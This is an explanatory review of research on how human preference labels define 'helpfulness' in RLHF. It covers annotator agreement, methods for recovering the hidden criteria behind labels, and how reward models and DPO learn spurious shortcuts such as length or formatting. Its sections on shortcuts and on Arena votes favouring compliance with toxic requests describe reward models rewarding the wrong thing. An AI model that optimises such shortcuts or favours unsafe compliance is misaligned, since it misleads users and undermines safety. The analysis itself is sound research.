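No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some annotators a definition of helpfulness and others none, then had them judge the same responses. The closest controlled test concerns hate speech. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

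| Instructions | Average agreement | Chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Use your own judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines made a very large difference and the short definition made no useful difference, so a sentence explaining that "helpful" means accurate, clear and relevant might achieve little. Detailed guidelines for helpfulness would be harder to write than a hate speech policy, because the right length for a response depends on the request.

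*HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that agreement on helpfulness scores rose from an initial kappa of 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers worked with their annotation vendor to clarify how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as judging helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. There was no control group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the clarifications and how much from practice or other changes. Zhang and colleagues report a much lower kappa for HelpSteer2, 0.389, but they included annotations that the public release left out and appear to have measured agreement on preferences, not on scores.

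Hosking and colleagues' first experiment hints that naming criteria changes what people reward. Workers who had checked for a list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than did the scores of workers who never saw the list. The researchers attribute this to priming. But each worker who checked for errors also gave the overall score, so an early impression could have shaped both. The comparison also doesn't measure whether annotators agreed.

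*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that changed the information, training or question people received before stating preferences. The tasks involved sequences of decisions, not chat responses. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some settings.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence to the contrary. A language model wrote legal work at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers assessed it. On some tasks the lawyers scored each document against a detailed checklist that legal experts had written for the task. On others they chose between two documents. They chose the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, while the checklist scores favoured it 54.2% of the time. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring.

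This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stated criteria, because the lawyers using the checklist also had to score documents one at a time. The checklists may not have covered the qualities that the researchers varied, such as depth and nuance. The better documents were also usually longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed which document was longer and asked again, they estimated that about 66% of the preference method's advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share would lower the preference method's result from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the checklist's, though length may have helped the checklist scores as well. Removing it may not be appropriate, since thorough legal work often has to be long.

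Even good guidelines leave annotators with decisions to make. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that annotators still have to interpret the request, work out which principles are relevant and decide which takes priority. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) estimated how often principles conflict by asking GPT-4o which of two responses each of 21 chatbot principles favoured. The response pairs came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and another safety dataset. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses, so annotators would have needed an order of priority as well as a list of principles.

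In the HH-RLHF pairs where at least one of the principles favoured one response and none favoured the other, annotators chose the other response 28.9% of the time. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary. That seems too strong, because the annotators had never seen these principles and GPT-4o may have misapplied them.

### Is agreement the right goal?

Annotators told always to choose the longer response would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would be useless. Annotators can also agree because they overlook the same problems. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, crowdworkers agreed fairly well about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). In the second, crowdworkers missed most of the errors that the researchers found. A fair test of new instructions would therefore measure not only agreement but also whether annotators caught independently verified errors,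 and whether they still favoured a response when only its tone or length had changed.

When people want different things, a rule can make annotators agree more without making the assistant more helpful to everyone. For example, annotators could all learn to prefer a 53-word answer about necklaces, but that wouldn't help the users who wanted the 356-word one.

Another option is to preserve the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favoured one response about as decisively on divided pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label. The gap between the two scores identified sharply divided pairs slightly worse than chance. Reward models that predicted a range of scores for each response identified them better, though far from perfectly, and the best predicted people's preferences about as accurately as ordinary models. Zhang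 and colleagues trained these models on data with several judgements per pair. HH-RLHF has only one, so it doesn't directly record which pairs would have divided people.

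## Recovering the hidden criteria from the labels

Nobody recorded why HH-RLHF's workers preferred one response to another, or why visitors to Chatbot Arena voted as they did. Researchers can still look for the criteria in the labels. If responses with bullet points win more often than similar responses without them, annotators probably rewarded bullet points, or something that tends to come with them.

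Researchers can look for hidden criteria by listing candidate qualities, such as politeness or humour, and testing each against the labels, but this finds only the qualities they thought to list. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that draws the candidates from the responses themselves.

### From two responses to a named feature

The method first compares the two responses without using the label. An embedding model converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, giving similar texts similar lists. Subtracting one list from the other shows how the responses differ, but not in a form that a person could read.

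Movva and colleagues made these differences readable by training a sparse autoencoder on them, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features at a time. They gave it 32 features per dataset, with about four active for a typical pair, so each feature tends to stand for one recurring difference. A feature's value is positive if response A shows more of the quality, negative if B does, and zero if the pair doesn't differ in that respect. For the two answers about the seasons, one active feature might be formatting and another the amount of detail. Allowing up to 128 features did not improve predictions of the labels and made a larger share of the features redundant.

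To name each feature, the researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs with extreme values on it and asked what distinguished the responses. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then applied that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers dropped the feature if the smaller model's judgements did not correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, they kept about 20 of the 32 features. The correlations averaged only 0.33, so the names describe the features only roughly.

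The labels come in at the last step, a separate logistic regression for each feature:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count between the responses, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the data. Because ℓ is in the formula, β measures whether the feature predicts the winner when length is held fixed. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, which is how often A wins when it has more of the quality than B, minus how often it wins when it has less. A change of +20 points means, roughly, that when two responses are equally long, the one with more of the quality wins 60% of the time.

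### Measurable and expressed preferences

A dataset's measurable preferences are the qualities on which its paired responses differ, and its expressed preferences are the qualities that predict which response won. The Community Alignment project showed that we can't infer a preference for a quality from the labels unless the responses differ on that quality.

PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the preferences a dataset can measure depend on where its responses come from. Both projects asked annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. On abortion, for example, some responses give substantive information and others decline to answer. Community Alignment had a single model write four responses with deliberately diverse values. Those responses are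 similar in style but differ in content, such as whether they stress social justice or practical steps.

Finding the measurable preferences doesn't require any labels, so a developer could check whether responses differ in the intended ways before paying anyone to compare them.

### What seven datasets reward

Movva and colleagues applied the method to Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, the Reddit comparisons in SHP, a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF, and the mixture of preference data used for the open model Tülu 3. Of 160 features with adequate descriptions, 98 significantly predicted the labels. These are some of the larger effects:

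| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs that differ on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
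| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| SHP (Reddit) | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 | 18% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| Tülu 3 mixture | Answers directly and with substance | +41 | 7% |

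Direct, relevant answers and structured formatting did well across datasets. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset.

The result for uncertainty in HH-RLHF seems to conflict with Anthropic's instructions, in which the company praised a response for admitting that it couldn't look up the price of a flight. But the feature combines honest uncertainty with evasion. Workers may not have minded an honest "I don't know" and only disliked responses that avoided a question the model could have answered. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these labels could learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty.

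The result for sustainability also has an innocent explanation. In the examples, the topic had little to do with the request. One user wanted ideas for stylish formal outfits. The winning response suggested a classic black tuxedo, while the losing one recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. The instruction to write responses with diverse values probably put sustainability into many conversations where nobody had asked about it. Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to be the main cause, since about 75% of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn from these labels that mentioning sustainability is bad, and penalize it even when a user wants advice about it.

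An average preference can also hide people who want the opposite. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate each annotator's preferences separately. Annotators preferred lists to prose by a wide margin overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred prose. Annotators differed more on this than on any other feature.

### How much the features recover

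If the features captured everything the annotators rewarded, they would predict the labels as well as a reward model given the full text. Movva and colleagues compared the two on five of the datasets using AUC, a measure of predictive accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model built on a 3-billion-parameter language model averaged 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over chance.

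| Dataset | AUC, features | AUC, reward model | Share of the gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| SHP (Reddit) | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The method thus explains Arena's votes almost as well as the reward model predicts them, but it misses most of what the reward model learned from HH-RLHF. Much of that loss happens before any features are extracted. Even with access to all 1,536 numbers, a simple predictor reached an AUC of only 0.647. The researchers suggest that the missing information may include whether a response was correct for its prompt, which is hard to tell from the responses alone. Letting the predictor combine information from the prompt and the response raised the AUC to 0.674, so the prompt explains some but not most of the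 gap.

Community Alignment's written explanations allow a different check. In 5,000 comparisons, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This supports the claim that the features reflect what annotators noticed. It is weaker evidence of what they liked, because the test ignored direction. An annotator who praised a discussion of AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI".

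### Datasets that reward opposite things

Each dataset had its own features, so Movva and colleagues compared the datasets on a common list of 12 fairly general features. They took 10,000 random pairs of responses from each of five datasets and had GPT-5-mini judge which response in each pair showed more of each feature. They again held length fixed.

Reddit and Arena users often preferred the opposite of what annotators in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment preferred. Giving a flippant joke instead of substantive advice raised a response's predicted win rate in Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters liked an informal, expressive tone, which PRISM's participants disliked more than any other listed feature. Reddit users favoured a critical stance that stressed harms and negative consequences, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured it.

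Developers often pool such datasets, as UltraFeedback did with SHP and HH-RLHF. If the labels in one dataset favor jokes and those in another disfavor them, the preferences could cancel out, as they can between individual annotators, or the larger dataset's preference could prevail.

However, a reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it could learn that jokes do well in reply to Reddit posts and badly in reply to requests for help. The two sets of labels would then be compatible. People might even be applying the same standard in both settings, that a response should suit the occasion. But when a new user's request resembles neither source, the labels don't determine which preference should apply.

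Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may also affect a model in unexpected ways, but they did not test this by training models on mixed datasets. Their comparison gives developers reason to check which preferences each dataset contains before combining datasets, but not to avoid combining them altogether.

The conflict over refusals is harder to explain by setting. HH-RLHF's labels favour responses that refuse violent or illegal requests, while Arena's strongest preference is against refusals. The researchers read the Arena pairs with the highest values on the refusal feature and found that one response had typically refused a toxic request and the other had complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. They also disfavoured responses that avoided sexual descriptions, and this effect persisted after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

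### Reversing 1,000 votes

To test whether these votes affect what a reward model learns, Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena's labels and evaluated it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark that measures whether reward models pick the right response. The model chose correctly 8.9% of the time, while random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values on the refusal feature, so that the refusal became the preferred response, and retrained the model. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and its accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

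This is stronger evidence than a correlation between a feature and the votes, because the researchers changed the labels and observed the effect on the model. It shows that a fairly small group of labels can make a reward model systematically prefer unsafe responses. But the improved model still failed on more than half the safety questions, and the researchers did not test a policy trained against it.

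By reversing the labels, the researchers overruled the voters' criteria instead of recovering them. The voters who chose the compliant response may have known exactly what they wanted. The researchers decided that refusing was better, and in effect they defined part of helpfulness after the votes were in.

The same change alters Arena's leaderboard, which ranks models with Elo ratings calculated from their wins and losses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models' ratings changed by at least 50 points. A model's rank on helpfulness can therefore depend heavily on whether refusing a harmful request counts as helpful.

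### Asking a language model for the rules

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the hidden criteria more directly. In constitutional AI, developers write principles and have a language model judge responses by them. Findeis and colleagues instead started with the judgements and looked for principles that would reproduce them.

The algorithm gives a language model a pair of responses, marks the preferred one, and prompts it for rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, and has the model apply each rule to the dataset. The algorithm then discards rules that rarely apply or that disagree with the labels more often than they agree. The best remaining rules form a short constitution. A language model tests the constitution by trying to reproduce the original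 choices from only the constitution and the responses.

The researchers first tried this on 30 artificial pairs labelled by known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The constitutions often came close to the real rules.

Human preferences were a harder test, because GPT-4o already agreed with most of the human labels in the AlpacaEval dataset without a constitution. Adding one did not improve its agreement, so high agreement there couldn't show that the rules had captured anything. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed all the labels. On the full reversed dataset of 648 pairs, half of which they kept for testing, a constitution raised agreement from 34% to 61%, so the rules had evidently captured something about the labels, but far from everything.

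They also used the algorithm to look for undesirable preferences. They generated 400 candidate rules, picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs from Arena, PRISM and AlpacaEval. A rule favouring numbered lists matched the human choice in 62% of the pairs it applied to in Arena, 72% in PRISM and 73% in AlpacaEval. A rule favouring neutrality over information matched 58% of choices in PRISM but only 41% in Arena, another sign that the labels in different datasets reflect different criteria.

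Movva and colleagues compared Inverse Constitutional AI with their own method, using each method's top ten features on each of five datasets. With length held fixed, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The older method did at least as well on the safety dataset, but its top ten features for Arena included neither Markdown formatting nor the preference for unsafe responses. Its rules also tended to be broader. One for Arena favoured responses that address the request "with creativity and clarity", which predicts some votes but hardly explains what voters meant by a better response.

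In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) adapted the earlier algorithm to measure a fixed list of traits. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, mark which response showed more of each trait, then compared its marks with the human choices. Their measure, called strength, runs from −1 to 1 and combines how closely a trait tracks the choices with how often it applies. In 10,000 Arena conversations from mid-2024, structured formatting scored 0.17 and verbosity 0.16. A trait that applied to every pair and scored 0.17 would match the human choice about 58% of the time.

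Factual correctness, as judged by Gemini, scored 0.11. Refusing scored only −0.05, which is compatible with the 31-point drop that Movva and colleagues report, because a trait that matters a lot in a few conversations has low strength across the whole dataset. Findeis and colleagues also confirmed that PRISM's participants preferred more polite and less casual language than Arena's voters did.

Their results for MultiPref suggest that stated expertise changes the size of these preferences more than their direction. Verbosity scored 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels, and 0.38 in GPT-4's labels. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 and the non-experts may follow simpler rules than the experts.

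### How much length alone reveals

*Data Checklist* (2024) measures, in bits, how much a single known feature reveals about the labels. A label that is equally likely to favour either response carries one bit of uncertainty. The researchers trained one copy of T5, a small language model, to predict the label from the feature and another to predict it with no input, then measured how much the feature reduced the uncertainty.

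In SHP, the full text of both responses provided 0.117 bits, and the difference in length alone provided 0.066. These figures are small because preferences are hard to predict. A predictor equally confident about every pair would extract 0.117 bits if it was right about 70% of the time and 0.066 bits if it was right about 65% of the time. In the helpful part of HH-RLHF, length provided 0.037 bits, equivalent to being right about 61% of the time.

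The text added 0.069 bits of information in SHP and 0.079 bits in HH-RLHF beyond what length had already provided. When the researchers removed the length difference in SHP by repeating the shorter response until it matched the longer one, T5 could still extract 0.031 bits. They also tested word rarity as a measure of complex language. It provided almost nothing across SHP as a whole, but it was informative in some specialist forums, including one for science questions.

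They then dropped every SHP pair in which one response was more than twice as long as the other, and trained a policy on the remaining pairs with DPO. Its responses averaged 56.6 words, compared with 108.8 for a policy trained on all the data. The filter also removed nearly half the pairs, so the smaller dataset could account for part of the difference.

The average lengths that Oprea and Bâra (2026) report in *Preference learning in shades of gray* don't rule out a preference for length in HH-RLHF. Chosen responses averaged only 16 characters more than rejected ones (956 versus 940), or about three words. But the paper's samples include the whole conversation, most of which is identical in both versions. If the averages do too, they understate the relative difference in length between the final responses, although the 16-character gap would be unaffected. The dataset also combines HH-RLHF's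 helpful and harmless parts, so the differences would partly cancel if longer responses tended to win in one part and shorter ones in the other.

An average can also hide a pattern within pairs. Suppose the chosen response is 20 words longer than the rejected one in nine pairs and 180 words shorter in the tenth. The chosen and rejected responses would have the same average length, yet picking the longer one would match the label nine times out of ten. So the small difference in averages is compatible with the finding in *Data Checklist* that length carries information about the labels.

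Oprea and Bâra's own reward models support this reading. Giving their best model a measure of length raised its AUC from 0.74 to 0.77. Also adding scores for toxicity, refusals and similarity to the prompt raised it to 0.84, even though chosen and rejected responses scored similarly on each of these measures separately. Their refusal measure is doubtful because it flagged about 72–73% of both chosen and rejected responses, far more than are likely to be real refusals.

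### What the labels can't settle

All these methods look for patterns that correlate with which response won, but those patterns may not be the reason it won. Findeis and colleagues point out that several constitutions may fit the same labels equally well, just as two very different reward models could fit the seasons pair. Controlling for length rules out only one alternative explanation, and it may hide part of the value of qualities, such as thoroughness, that usually take more words.

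The annotators' reasons help in judging whether a pattern is a dataset artefact, but they aren't needed to predict whether a model can learn it. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn from any feature that predicts the labels, whether or not that feature caused the annotators' choice. The sustainability result is therefore a warning to developers, even though annotators probably had nothing against sustainability.

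The largest gap concerns correctness. Movva and colleagues filtered out requests with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, because correctness might dominate those labels and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their results therefore describe what people reward when there is no single right answer, and can't show how much accuracy annotators would give up for better formatting or a more confident tone. The question about the seasons has a correct answer, so a filter like theirs should have removed it. They also kept only English conversations.

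## How an unexplained label turns into a shortcut

When rewarding length fits the labels just as well as rewarding correctness, the weight a reward model learns to give each may depend on factors unrelated to helpfulness.

### Many rewards fit the same labels

Suppose every pair in a dataset contrasts a correct response with an incorrect one that is 60 words shorter, and annotators prefer the correct response 73% of the time. To fit these labels, a reward model has to score the correct response one point higher. It can do so in many ways:

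| Points for being correct | Points per 60 words | Lead of the correct response in the dataset | Lead of a correct response over an incorrect one that is 120 words longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

All four reward models have the same loss, and their losses would stay equal even with a million more pairs of the same kind. But two of them would give the higher score to the long incorrect response in the last column.

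The preference data don't single out one reward, which is a problem of identifiability. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are infinite. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a spurious feature in preference pairs can therefore be indistinguishable from one that matters.

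Something other than the labels then determines which weights the model learns. For example, developers often penalise large weights during training to stop a model from overfitting. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, it favours the second row of the table, where the squares add up to 0.5, over the first and third rows, where they add up to 1. The model would then weight length and correctness equally, although no annotator had expressed an opinion about length.

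### From a slight tilt to a habit

Annotators may also have a mild preference for length itself. Suppose they see many pairs of equally good responses, one 60 words longer than the other, and choose the longer one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap that fits this is

r(longer) − r(shorter) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

The optimal policy in the formula that DPO starts from multiplies the odds of the longer response by exp(0.405 / β), which equals 1.5^(1/β). With β = 0.1, a common choice for DPO, that factor is about 58.

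| β | Odds of the longer response multiplied by | Share of longer responses, if the two were equally likely at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the annotators' own split, but at β = 0.1 it almost always chooses the option they only slightly favoured. The reward model predicts the annotators' choices perfectly, so the amplification comes from optimising the score much harder than the annotators followed it, not from a fitting error.

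The size of the scores matters as much as β. As Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still produce different policies. Measuring only how often a reward model picks the right response would not detect the difference.

These figures describe the optimum, and training usually stops short of it. They also apply to responses of equal quality. If correct responses beat incorrect ones of the same length 90% of the time, correctness is worth about 2.2 points, which outweighs the 0.405 points for 60 extra words. But a reward model may extrapolate, adding another 0.405 points for every further 60 words. An incorrect response more than 325 words longer would then outscore the correct one, even if no annotator saw such a pair.

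Perhaps 60% of people really do find the longer response more helpful and the rest don't, in which case the 60% isn't a bias. The policy would still write the longer one 98% of the time.

### When annotators apply different criteria

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examined what a reward model learns from people who disagree. They define hidden context as anything that influences the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which criterion they were applying. Vague instructions can create hidden context because annotators who interpret them differently are in effect labelling for different objectives.

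Consider a short, a medium and a long response to the same prompt. Sixty percent of annotators rank them in the order short, medium, long, and the other 40% rank them medium, long, short.

| Response | Wins against short | Wins against medium | Wins against long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most annotators prefer the short response to the other two, but the medium one has the highest average. That average is the response's Borda count, named after a voting rule in which candidates earn points for their place on each ballot. With two points for first place and one for second, the medium response would average 1.4 points per ballot, the short one 1.2 and the long one 0.4, which gives the same order.

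Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, assuming unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score. In the example, the fitted model scores the medium response 0.31 points above the short one, so it predicts that the medium response will win 58% of their direct comparisons, when it actually wins 40%. A policy that starts with equal probability on each response and is trained on these scores with β = 0.1 would write the medium response about 95% of the time. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) makes the general point that the Bradley–Terry model may not recover the true preferences when those preferences lack the structure it assumes.

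This may be a good outcome, since the medium response is everyone's first or second choice, while the short one is the last choice of 40%. But nobody decided that the assistant should follow this voting rule, and its results depend on which alternatives the developer happened to include. Without the long response, the short one would win 60–40. The short one could also come first if the dataset contained all three but mostly compared it with the medium one.

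The Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If the 60% who prefer the short response pretend to like the long one better than the medium one, the averages become 60% for short, 50% for long and 40% for medium, so the short response wins. A crowdworker paid by the task has little reason to do this, but someone with a stake in the assistant's answers might.

Preference labels also don't record how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Their votes train the chatbot to mention the grant less, which spares them a small annoyance but may leave a poorer student without the means to attend college. The researchers proved that no method can always recover each response's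 average benefit from such comparisons alone. Numerical ratings of benefit could in principle make this possible, but they would give more influence to people with extreme preferences, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

Disagreement between annotators does not always distort the reward model's ranking. If annotators share a criterion and make the same kind of random errors on every response, the reward model generally ranks responses by their average benefit, because the errors cancel out.

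To test whether hidden context shows up in real labels, the researchers used HH-RLHF to train reward models that gave each response a range of scores. They then calculated the share of the variation in scores that the text accounted for. It was 0.89 for the helpful part, 0.77 for the harmless part and 0.53 for both together. A second version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the values depend on the version used, the drop when the two parts are combined is more informative than any single value. The test doesn't measure how much of the variation within the helpful part comes from workers' different ideas of helpfulness.

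Pooling also affected how ordinary reward models judged responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into doing harm. Given pairs of responses, a model trained on the harmless part of the data preferred the harmful response 4% of the time, one trained on the helpful part 52%, and one trained on both 25%. Scoring each response by the low end of its range of possible scores reduced the 25% figure to 13% in one version, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness.

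The workers in this case had answered two different questions. Pooling their labels erased which question each label answered, and a better definition of helpfulness would not have restored that information.

### Shortcuts from correct labels

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses whether a model can still learn a shortcut from labels given by annotators who all judge by the same standard of quality and nothing else.

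They describe each response by a list of features. Core features determine how good a response is, and spurious features have no bearing on quality, though they may accompany it. The policy's implied score is a weighted sum of all the features. The researchers also assume that training changes the scores only a little, which lets them replace the logistic curve with a straight line. The weights then settle where

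Σ · w = (2 / β) · μ

Here w is the change in the weights, and μ lists the average difference between winner and loser on each feature. Each entry in the matrix Σ is the average product of the differences on two features, so Σ shows which differences tend to occur together. Spurious features can gain weight in two ways.

One way a shortcut forms is through mean spurious bias, when preferred responses have more of a feature on average. At the start of training, the policy's implied scores favour neither response in a pair, so every pair counts equally in the first update. If preferred responses are longer on average, that update increases the weight on length.

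The other is core–spurious correlation, when the winner's lead in a spurious feature varies with its lead in quality. This can happen even if winners and losers have the same average length. Suppose that in half the pairs the winner is three points better and 60 words longer, and in the other half it is one point better and 60 words shorter. A model that scored quality alone would predict the winner with high confidence in the first half and less in the second. It can reduce its loss by deducting points for length. This lowers its confidence in the easy pairs, which adds a little loss, and raises it in the close pairs, which removes more. According to the formula, 60 extra words lower a response's score as much as one point of quality raises it. The model learns to penalize length even though the better response won every time.

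A remedy for one of these mechanisms may not fix the other. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) adds pairs to cancel the average difference in style between winning and losing responses, but acknowledges that this does not remove the effect of correlation.

Moya and colleagues conclude that spurious features generally receive some weight however much data there is. They allow an exception when the two effects cancel exactly, which they treat as a rare coincidence. But in an important case the cancellation isn't a coincidence, so correct labels don't make a shortcut inevitable. If annotators choose with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to quality alone, and the reward model can infer quality from the text, then with unlimited data the full logistic loss is lowest when spurious features have no weight. One of the researchers' own simulations used annotators like these.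 The weight on spurious features rose early in training and then drifted down, although it was still above the predicted level when training ended.

A reward model is much more likely to learn a shortcut when quality is harder to detect than a feature that correlates with it. Suppose annotators always choose the correct response, and it is the longer one in 80% of pairs. The reward model can measure length exactly but identifies the correct response only 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to length. When length and the model's judgement of correctness favour different responses, length is right about 63% of the time. The model is therefore most accurate if it always picks the longer response, which is right in 80% of pairs, compared with 70% if it ignores length. On new pairs of the same kind, the shortcut looks like an improvement. If long and short responses are correct equally often,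 its accuracy drops to 50%.

An experiment by Moya and colleagues with a small neural network resembles this case, because one of the spurious features tracked quality with far less noise than the core features did. When the researchers reversed the relationship between the spurious features and quality, the network chose correctly only about 25% of the time. Its accuracy was no better after training on 128,000 pairs than on 2,000. More data help a model estimate the pattern in its training set more precisely but don't prepare it for a different one.

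The shortcut does harm only if the pattern it relies on changes between training and use. RLHF itself can cause this change, because a policy rewarded for length will write long responses whether or not they are better.

### The hotel test

Moya and colleagues also tested a language model on a task where they knew every label was right. They generated descriptions of hotels and calculated each hotel's value to a particular traveller from its price, distance, star rating and amenities. They always labelled the hotel with the higher value as the better one. Seven other details did not affect the value: street number, floor number, building age, year of renovation, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. But in the training data, these details had a correlation of 0.99 with value, so better hotels also had bigger lobbies and more staff.

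The researchers used DPO with β = 0.1 to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 5,000 such pairs. They then measured how often it chose the better hotel when the irrelevant details were correlated with value as in training, uncorrelated with it, or correlated in the opposite direction.

| Irrelevant details in the test | Ordinary pairs only | With high-contrast ties | With low-contrast ties |
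|---|---|---|---|
| Track value, as in training | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Unrelated to value | 74% | 83% | 82% |
| Reversed | 64% | 87% | 77% |

The first column of results shows that a language model can learn shortcuts even from labels that contain no errors. The model had also learned something about price and distance, because otherwise it would have scored below chance on the reversed test.

The last two columns show the effect of tie training. The researchers added pairs of hotels with nearly equal value and chose each winner by coin toss. These ties made up 30% of the enlarged training set. In the high-contrast version, one hotel in each pair had the most impressive irrelevant details possible and the other had the least impressive.

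Coin tosses work because the average loss is lowest when the model scores both hotels equally. If it scores one hotel a point higher, its loss is 0.31 when the toss matches that ranking and 1.31 when it doesn't, an average of 0.81. If it scores them equally, the loss is always 0.69. Training therefore pushes the two scores together, and since the hotels hardly differ in value, the model does this by putting less weight on the irrelevant details. Price and distance keep their influence because the ordinary pairs still reward it.

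The tie-trained models saw more data than the original one, which might have helped by itself. But both versions of tie training added the same number of pairs, and the version with high-contrast ties scored ten points higher on the reversed test. In a separate series of runs, accuracy on that test rose by 11 points when ties made up 10% of the training set and by 22 points when they made up half.

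The test is evidence of a mechanism, but it doesn't measure how large the problem is in real preference data. A correlation of 0.99 is extreme. For comparison, length alone in the helpful part of HH-RLHF was about as informative as a predictor that is right 61% of the time. Moya and colleagues say that trials on natural preference data are still needed. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on choosing the most useful ties, also relies on tasks with controlled spurious features.

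Many travellers would care about a hotel's chain tier and building age. The researchers could call both irrelevant only because they had written the formula for a hotel's value. Most helpfulness datasets lack such a complete definition of quality.

### What a definition could prevent

The research summary *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* distinguishes labels that reward the wrong thing from models that generalise wrongly from good labels. A definition of helpfulness affects the labels. It could stop annotators from choosing the longer of two equally good responses because length looks like effort. It could also lead annotators who had been judging by different standards to use the same one, if they accept the definition and can apply it.

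But a rule against rewarding length would have to work very well. Suppose it reduces the annotators' preference for the longer of two equally good responses from 60% to 52%. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy still writes the longer one 69% of the time. Even a preference of 51% becomes 60%. Developers who can't fully remove a bias from their labels may need a larger β, which also limits how much the policy improves in other ways.

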